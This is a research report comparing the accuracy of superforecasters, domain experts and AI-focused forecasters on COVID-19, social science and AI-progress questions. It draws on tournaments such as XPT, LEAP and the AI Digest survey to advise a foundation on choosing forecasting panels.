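The Arb review splits the belief into separate claims. Arb's reviewers are 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They call the first claim almost trivial because forecasters follow current affairs more closely and try harder. They found few studies that compared forecasters with experts, and most were weak because the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to make a good pooled forecast. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

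Even Tetlock's 2005 study didn't test whether generalists match experts, though many people remember it as showing that they do. The "dilettantes" who did as well as the specialists also had doctorates, but were forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

Only one study in the review compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. It was an unpublished extension of a disease tournament that Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*. In the original tournament, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months. People with a health background made up 69% of the participants and seven of the ten best performers, so that background gave them no visible edge. The company Hypermind had recruited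 132 of the participants for their forecasting skill, and they took five of the top ten places despite being under a quarter of the field. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the winner was one of only five public health professionals among Hypermind's recruits.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, revised their conclusions a year later in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They tentatively give top forecasters a small advantage over experts in the fields that researchers have studied, and suspect an advantage of 10% or more over experts who have no training in probabilistic forecasting. They report that experts with forecasting experience did best of all in the disease tournament. They also see a practical reason to hire generalists even where the best expert is better. Forecasters have public scores, so a client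 can find a top one, but a client who chooses an expert by credentials may end up with an average one. No one yet knows whether top forecasters beat top experts.

### Epidemiologists and Metaculus

In spring 2020, researchers surveyed infectious disease experts every week about the course of COVID-19. Starting with the tenth survey, Metaculus users answered the same questions. These users were self-selected and not necessarily superforecasters. Metaculus published a comparison after nine questions had resolved, one of them ambiguously.

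On four questions, forecasters divided their probability among several ranges. For the number of confirmed US cases by 10 May, the experts gave the correct range 24% and Metaculus gave it 63%. Over the four questions the experts' average Brier score was 0.66 and Metaculus's was 0.30. (These scores add up the errors over all the ranges, so they don't compare with scores on yes-or-no questions.) Four other questions asked for a number:

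| Question | Experts' error | Metaculus's error |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Deaths in Illinois | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| New daily cases in Georgia | 58.4% | 6.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 11.2% |

Each group was closer on two of the four, and most of the gap in the averages comes from Georgia. Without it, the experts' average error was 14.9% and Metaculus's was 12.8%. The ambiguous question asked for US cases on 26 April, but its literal wording referred to the previous day's total, and some Metaculus users predicted that instead. Metaculus did worse on this question, scoring 1.10 against the experts' 0.73. Adding it to the four range questions would narrow the gap to about 0.7 for the experts and 0.46 for Metaculus. Metaculus was ahead in this comparison, but the comparison covers only a handful of related questions from a few weeks of one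 pandemic, and Metaculus did the analysis itself.

The experts had done much worse in March. Eighteen of them jointly gave an 80% chance that the US would report between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. The count was 139,061, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021), a study of British forecasts. The miss shows that the experts were overconfident, but not that generalists would have done better, because Metaculus users hadn't answered the same question.

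The British study found that experts predicted more accurately than laypeople. In April 2020, 140 experts and 2,086 laypeople predicted the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK and the median layperson 20,000. The official count was 75,346. Participants also gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Such ranges should contain the answer to three questions out of four, but the experts' ranges did so for only 1.8 on average.

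In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) report on a tournament in the summer of 2021 that collected forecasts from 90 participants, 21 of whom described themselves as experts. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the combined crowd beat either group alone on both cases and deaths, though this may be partly because it was larger. Which group came second on deaths depended on the scoring. On the raw numbers, the experts were 3% worse than the combined crowd and the non-experts 14% worse, but on a logarithmic scale, which treats errors as proportions, the experts were 29% worse and the non-experts 6%.

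### Predicting the results of experiments

Social science allows larger comparisons because a researcher can ask many people to predict the same experiment. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) used an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a simple task under 18 different incentives, such as payment or comparison with their peers. Forecasters saw the results for three incentives and predicted the other 15. The forecasters were 208 academic experts, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers.

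The experts' average forecast was off by 5% of the average score, and individual experts were off by 8%. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, highly cited researchers did slightly worse than others, and having written about a particular incentive didn't help. The experts predicted the amount of effort better than the undergraduates, MBA students and online workers did, but these groups ranked the incentives from least to most effective just as well. The online workers' pooled ranking correlated more closely with the results than the experts' did, at 0.95 against 0.83.

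The foundation needs a good ranking to know which of several safeguards will work best, but it needs the right level to know whether a risk exceeds its 2% threshold. The experts had an advantage in getting the level right.

DellaVigna and Pope then looked for the best forecasters among the non-experts. They used effort, confidence and accuracy on one simple incentive to predict who would do well on the others, and checked the predictions on data they hadn't used to build the method. The top 20% of undergraduates and PhD students chosen this way beat the experts by 15%. This compares selected students with unselected experts, and the PhD students weren't really laypeople. But using the same method to select among the experts improved accuracy much less, so selecting only the students doesn't fully explain their advantage.

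*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the project's field did not help. A panel of motivated people who made repeated forecasts did better, and some individuals were accurate across studies. More confident forecasters were less accurate, but the opposite was true among PhD students, MBA students and online workers in the 2016 study, so confidence is an unreliable basis for choosing panel members.

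Social scientists forecast societal trends more accurately if they had expertise in the topic, used simpler models and relied on past data, according to *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023). The study compared them with 802 members of the public on trends such as political polarisation. As a group, the scientists had a statistically significant lead over the public on only a few of the 12 topics, according to R-bloggers' *Telling the future is hard* (2023), and on average they did no better than simple statistical methods.

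### Which questions favour whom

Generalists do best when there are plenty of comparable past cases. A careful outsider can look up the same history as a specialist, and the social scientists' results suggest that a specialist who relies on a favourite theory instead will do worse. There is such a history for AI benchmark scores and spending on computing, but not for a loss of control over an advanced AI system.

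Specialised knowledge helps when the answer depends on something an outsider can't quickly learn. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the incentives differed by about a paragraph of instructions, which anyone could read. At the other extreme, IFP notes that people without deep training often can't even understand a question in research mathematics. Forecasting COVID-19 deaths lies in between, because deaths follow infections after a delay that a model can capture. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, an earlier study by Bosse's team, a human crowd beat the combined computer models on cases but lost to them on deaths. The British follow-up didn't clearly repeat this pattern.

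Private information can matter as much as training. US intelligence agencies called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and very high later, while Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. Employees of an AI company who have tested an unreleased model may have a similar advantage over everyone else, including most AI safety forecasters.

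Feedback helps people correct their mistakes and helps clients find out who is good at their work. The disease tournament's questions lasted 47 days on average. Forecasters can still learn something from questions about next year's benchmark scores, which take longer to resolve, but they can't learn anything from the outcome of a question about extinction by 2100.

Complex questions can favour either experts or generalists. The Arb review predicts that expertise will help in technically complex fields such as machine learning. But a question can also be complex because the answer depends on many different things, which can favour generalists. Reported COVID-19 cases depended on testing, government policy and public behaviour as well as on the virus, and no single profession covers all of these. The same is true of counts of AI accidents, which depend on what models can do, how companies use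 them and whether anyone reports the harm.

AI questions therefore fall in quite different places. The placements below are judgements based on these comparisons, not results from a study of AI forecasts.

| AI question | Comparable past cases | Specialised knowledge | Feedback | Range of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an existing benchmark next year | Many | Helps to spot a break in the trend | Within a year | Narrow |
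| New AI law within two years | Some, from other technologies | More political than technical | Within two years | Wide |
| First model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen | Few | Essential, in both AI and biology | Irregular | Moderate |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | None that people agree on | Needed, but experts disagree on which kind | None in time to help | Very wide |

A generalist with a good record should be able to compete on the benchmark and law questions. The pathogen question needs specialists, preferably ones who have practised forecasting. The foundation can't assume that either group's record elsewhere will carry over to the catastrophe question, because COVID-19 case counts and online experiments are poor stand-ins for it.

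## How mixed panels did on AI questions that have resolved

Several mixed panels have made forecasts about AI since 2022, and some of their questions have resolved. Most of this evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which recruited the forecasters, wrote the questions and scored the answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-term questions went together with particular beliefs about the long term. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. (Its page *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has the two numbers the wrong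 way round.)

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the experts as people who typically worked on these risks in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks. Some specialised in AI, and others in another danger or in existential risk generally. The organisers also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, where concern about AI is common. Some of the experts were therefore probably AI safety forecasters, but the accuracy results don't separate them from the rest.

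The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. In the fourth, each mixed team could read another team's arguments before finalising its forecasts. By October, the superforecasters had had a good chance to hear the experts' case for rapid AI progress, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain any remaining gap between the two groups' forecasts.

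The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once those years had passed. They couldn't wait for the outcomes of questions about 2100, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This can pull everyone towards the consensus they expect. The near-term questions avoid this problem because their prizes depend on what happens. The organisers also designed the incentives to encourage participants to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

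### Four AI results that surprised both groups

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) highlights four of the AI questions. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

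The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were still too cautious. If these figures are the chances the forecasters gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated forecaster should average about 50% over many such questions, because the result should fall above the forecaster's median as often as below it. The experts averaged about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%.

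If the four questions count as separate pieces of evidence, the gap between the groups looks decisive. The experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. The product of these ratios is about 65, so the four outcomes together would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

But multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions were independent, and they clearly weren't. Better language models raised the results on all four tests, two of which consist of competition mathematics, and anyone who expected fast AI progress would have done well on every question. If the four amount to a single question, the ratio is only about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios. That is a weak reason to favor the experts on questions about AI benchmarks. The institute also picked these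 four from a longer list that included other measures of AI progress, so they may not be typical.

Spending on the largest AI training runs gives a slightly different picture. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The superforecasters' figure for current spending was $35 million, while the experts' figure and Epoch's were both $60 million. On yearly growth in spending, however, both groups were far below Epoch:

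| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on a training run | $35 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

This comparison suggests that the experts knew more about the state of AI in 2022 than about how quickly it was changing. It doesn't measure anyone's forecasting accuracy, because Epoch's figures are estimates rather than outcomes, and the "experts" here include people forecasting outside their own field.

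### Why the groups were level overall

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary.) Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of the field and the bottom 3%.

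The experts could lead on AI and still only tie overall because so few of the questions were about AI benchmarks. The institute used its own accuracy measure, but the Brier score, where lower is better, gives a rough illustration. If each of the four AI outcomes counts as an event that happened, the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. That large lead on four questions shrinks to about 0.025 per question over all 38, and the superforecasters could cancel it by scoring about 0.03 better on each of the other 34.

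Superforecasters came closer than experts on two questions about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

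On the hydrogen and carbon capture questions, as on the AI ones, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Expecting faster progress was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and in 2022 the AI specialists happened to work on one that went on to advance quickly. Too few questions have resolved to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters when choosing a panel, because only the first explanation is a reason to trust AI experts if progress slows.

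Many of the other questions could hardly have shown a difference in accuracy between the groups, because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If one forecaster gives a rare event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009. The second forecaster may have been wrong by a factor of three, but this has a negligible effect on the average score.

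The same feature of the questions helped two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either method. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical participant to around the 84th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

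Pooling forecasts improved accuracy by more than five times the largest gap between groups. A foundation that pays for only one expert or superforecaster, however carefully chosen, therefore loses more accuracy by not pooling than it is likely to gain by choosing the better group. Where there is a trend to extend, the foundation should also have someone extend it in a spreadsheet before paying for any forecasts.

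### Biology tests and laboratory work

Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would progress on the virology test described earlier, where o3 matched top virologists about five years ahead of the typical forecast. The question belonged to a set of 13 scenarios in which AI gained some biological capability. Most experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by spring 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably reached a second one too, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

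The 46 experts were qualified in biology. Of these, 78% had a doctorate, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. That expertise didn't help them predict the speed of AI progress, and the summary of the results doesn't show that the 22 generalists did any better. The forecasts were for when AI would outperform the best of five teams, while the institute describes o3 as able to match top performers, but this difference is too small to make the forecasts accurate.

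In the later laboratory trial, most forecasters made the opposite error, expecting AI models to help novices much more than they did. Parry and colleagues also asked what share of novices would complete all three core tasks with only the internet. The median superforecaster predicted 8% and the median virologist 30%, and the true figure was 6.6%. So the virologists underestimated how hard the work would be for novices without AI.

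Parry and colleagues then ranked all 77 forecasters on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, and none of the 17 virologists made the list. In more than 75% of repeated resamples of the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Almost everyone had guessed too high, so the lowest median was the most accurate. The ordering is fairly stable, but it comes from a single trial, so the same objection applies as with the four AI benchmarks. A group could have done well here simply by expecting less from AI, which would have hurt its accuracy on the benchmarks.

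These results are easier to reconcile if test scores and practical effects are forecast separately. An AI model can answer written questions about a failed experiment but not give a beginner steady hands or tell them what they've forgotten to mention. An older tournament shows a similar split. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the non-benchmark questions had little to do with AI, such as one about supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

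An earlier, smaller round on Metaculus is more relevant to choosing a panel because its forecasters included both top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. On the 11 resolved questions that asked for a number, their average logarithmic score was 1.77, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treated every value in the range as equally likely would score zero. But the two rounds asked different questions, and 11 questions is a very small sample. Prieto also doesn't report separate scores for the safety experts, so it is unclear whether they improved the panel or the top Metaculus users would have done as well without them.

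The biology surveys also raise a doubt about conditional forecasts. Experts in the first survey expected the yearly risk of an epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, which it then did. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the new group included more superforecasters and the definition of an outbreak now also covered $1 trillion in damage, but the second median is far below 1.5%. People who say that a piece of news would multiply the risk by five may raise their estimates much less when the news arrives, so a foundation that relies on conditional forecasts should survey forecasters again once the condition is met.

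Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel again three months after the first survey, and 65 people replied. After learning the trial's results, 26 of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also saw each other's forecasts, and their estimates moved much closer together.

The panel expected 7% of the AI group to complete the tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a narrow range given that no one had yet tested the newer models in this way. The forecasters may have stayed too close to the 5.2% they had just seen. They said that if a future trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

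### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Repeated surveys show how forecasters change their minds, which the 2022 tournament could not do after it closed.

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought out prominent experts policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is a good guide to what influential people think. Most of the superforecasters come from IARPA's tournament, and the rest qualified by being highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

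For most quantities, panellists give three values, which they think have a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of being too high. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. The superforecasters tended to write more, with 47% of their explanations running to over 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant. This is surprising if one expects technical knowledge to lead to a distinctive view of AI's future, though computer scientists who work on other branches of AI may have no special insight into language models.

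LEAP's clearest early miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI's best score on the hardest set of problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The best score for 2026 will therefore be at least 33%.

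The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The set contained only 15, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post. When the survey went out, the four best models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was about three too low. That is still a clear miss, because the question was about the score, but 15 problems are too few to tell us much about how much better the models had become at programming.

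This question also doesn't show which group forecast better, because the institute gives the experts' median but not the superforecasters'. It reports only that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. The institute hopes to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like this and see what they believe about other subjects. Its reports on this survey and on two later ones, from spring 2026, do not compare the groups' accuracy.

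### Whether the gap has closed

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it would take a human expert, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

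The table compares this forecast with others from the same survey and with one from the next survey, in May and June 2026. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong human professionals on nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
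| Year most panellists agree AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |

The superforecasters gave the higher number or earlier date in every row, though the difference in the second is slight. The eight-hour question hasn't resolved, but both groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 already look low. When the survey opened, the longest task was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was most of the progress expected for 2026, with more than seven months of the year left.

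Both groups' dates for eight-hour tasks also look late. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at one doubling a year, AI would get there around September 2027. The panellists may have expected progress to slow, or many may have answered before METR published the Mythos result. If AI does reach eight-hour tasks before 2028, both medians will have been too late, and the experts' median will have been further off.

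The panel's superforecasters moved closer to the experts in their forecasts of AI's overall importance. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists predicted where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

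This is better evidence of convergence than a comparison between LEAP and the 2022 tournament, because the same people answered the same question twice. The tournament's experts had mostly worked on existential risks, while LEAP's include many economists and policy specialists. A smaller gap in LEAP could therefore mean that superforecasters now expect more from AI, that LEAP's experts expect less than the tournament's experts would, or both. The table also doesn't show that superforecasters have overtaken AI safety forecasters, because LEAP doesn't report results for AI safety forecasters as a group.

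The reversal is not general either. In the survey that covered LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts still tended to expect more progress than the superforecasters when the groups disagreed. They predicted that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, while the superforecasters predicted 86, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the most recent of these surveys, both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

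People within a group often disagree much more than the groups do. A quarter of LEAP's experts predicted that in 2040, drugs discovered with AI would account for more than half of sales from newly approved US drugs, while another quarter predicted under 10%. In the biology survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for the outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

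Murphy and colleagues divide the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts. One is each person's own uncertainty, and the other is disagreement between people. A standard way to do this is

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of the people's central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects a benchmark score of about 40% and another expects 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance from personal uncertainty is 100. Their central forecasts are each 10 points from the average of 50%, so the variance from disagreement is also 100, and each source accounts for half of the total. The split in the LEAP experts' forecasts was almost the same, with 49% of the variation due to personal uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

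A foundation that asks one expert would therefore see only about half of the panel's uncertainty, even if that expert gave an honest range. Replacing that expert with another could easily change the answer more than replacing the experts with superforecasters.

Some questions on which the superforecasters and experts disagreed in 2022 have not yet resolved. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

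## How forecasters inside the AI safety community have done

Neither the 2022 tournament nor LEAP reports separate results for AI safety forecasters. The closest substitute is a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress. At the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

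### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that every question was optional. AI Digest found its 421 respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. About 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

Half the respondents expected machines by 2030 that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community. Holding these views doesn't mean the respondents work on AI risk, so they are only a rough stand-in for AI safety forecasters.

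Five questions were about the best AI score on a benchmark at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. The others test software engineering (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity (Cybench), simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). Two more were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem.

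| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts were mostly right on benchmarks, with Cybench as the one real miss. But the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by the same factor, nearly 1.8, if one compares expected with actual gains. Respondents expected a rise of about 16 points on SWE-bench Verified and scores rose 9, while on Cybench they expected 27 and scores rose 47. This comparison is slightly harsh on the SWE-bench forecast, because OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey,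 and people who answered earlier had started from 55%. The trend extrapolation by Pimpale and colleagues, which used no panel, missed by about as much, giving 87% for SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026.

The near-perfect FrontierMath result was also partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high afterwards, so the overall median fell between the two.

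Some of the outcomes are also inexact. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and another model might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. A gap of a few points on either benchmark therefore means little.

### Why some questions were harder

Benchmarks usually have a trend that forecasters can extend, and a percentage score can't go above 100, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Respondents did worst on Cybench, partly because some didn't extend the trend. They wrote that the tasks were hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

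Revenue had a trend too, but the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. The $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, whereas revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, and this splits almost evenly:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.8/3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

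If respondents multiplied the number they saw by a growth rate, as many of their written explanations suggest, then about half of the miss therefore came from the starting figure and half from underestimating growth. Even Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted only about $17 billion. She had somewhat overestimated AI's performance on most of the benchmarks.

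The respondents made the opposite mistake on public concern, expecting it to rise by about 1.6 percentage points when it rose by about 0.2. Some thought that job losses and worries about AI safety would cause a sudden jump. Epoch AI suspects that many chose a round number, but also compares them to technologists who overestimate the importance of their own technology.

Four further questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models:

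| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The persuasion question became void because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. On the other three, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but these forecasts show no sign of the skill that the benchmark forecasts suggest.

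The biological question is the most interesting of these for anyone worried about catastrophe. To reach OpenAI's "high" level, a model had to either help experts develop a new kind of threat or give meaningfully better help to people with basic training. Many respondents doubted that models could help experts in this way. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that but underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Yet in the laboratory trial by Parry and colleagues, novices with models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. So although the respondents clearly misjudged what OpenAI would decide, it is less clear that they misjudged what a novice could do with a model.

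Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. The figure was 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. However, everyone faced the same outcome on each question, so the 81% depends on five related results. Only 111 to 149 people gave a usable range on each question, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, and the 81% may still be based on the old value.

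### Worldview as a sign of skill

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected them later, but they were not more accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with +0.059 for the later group, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference is tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

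A foundation should therefore judge forecasters by their scores, rather than taking an early date for AGI as a sign that someone understands AI or a late one as a sign of good judgement. However, nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so even the "late" group in this comparison contained few real sceptics.

The result also weakens the case for using benchmark scores to infer when human-level AI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) points out that the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machines in 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for 2030. But respondents who expected them later did just as well on the same benchmarks. People with different timelines may agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland,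 who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check it. In February 2026 they checked it themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario on each prediction, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

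The scenario reaches the start of 2027 about 21 months after publication and the end of 2027 after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, the authors calculated, reaching the same points would take 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

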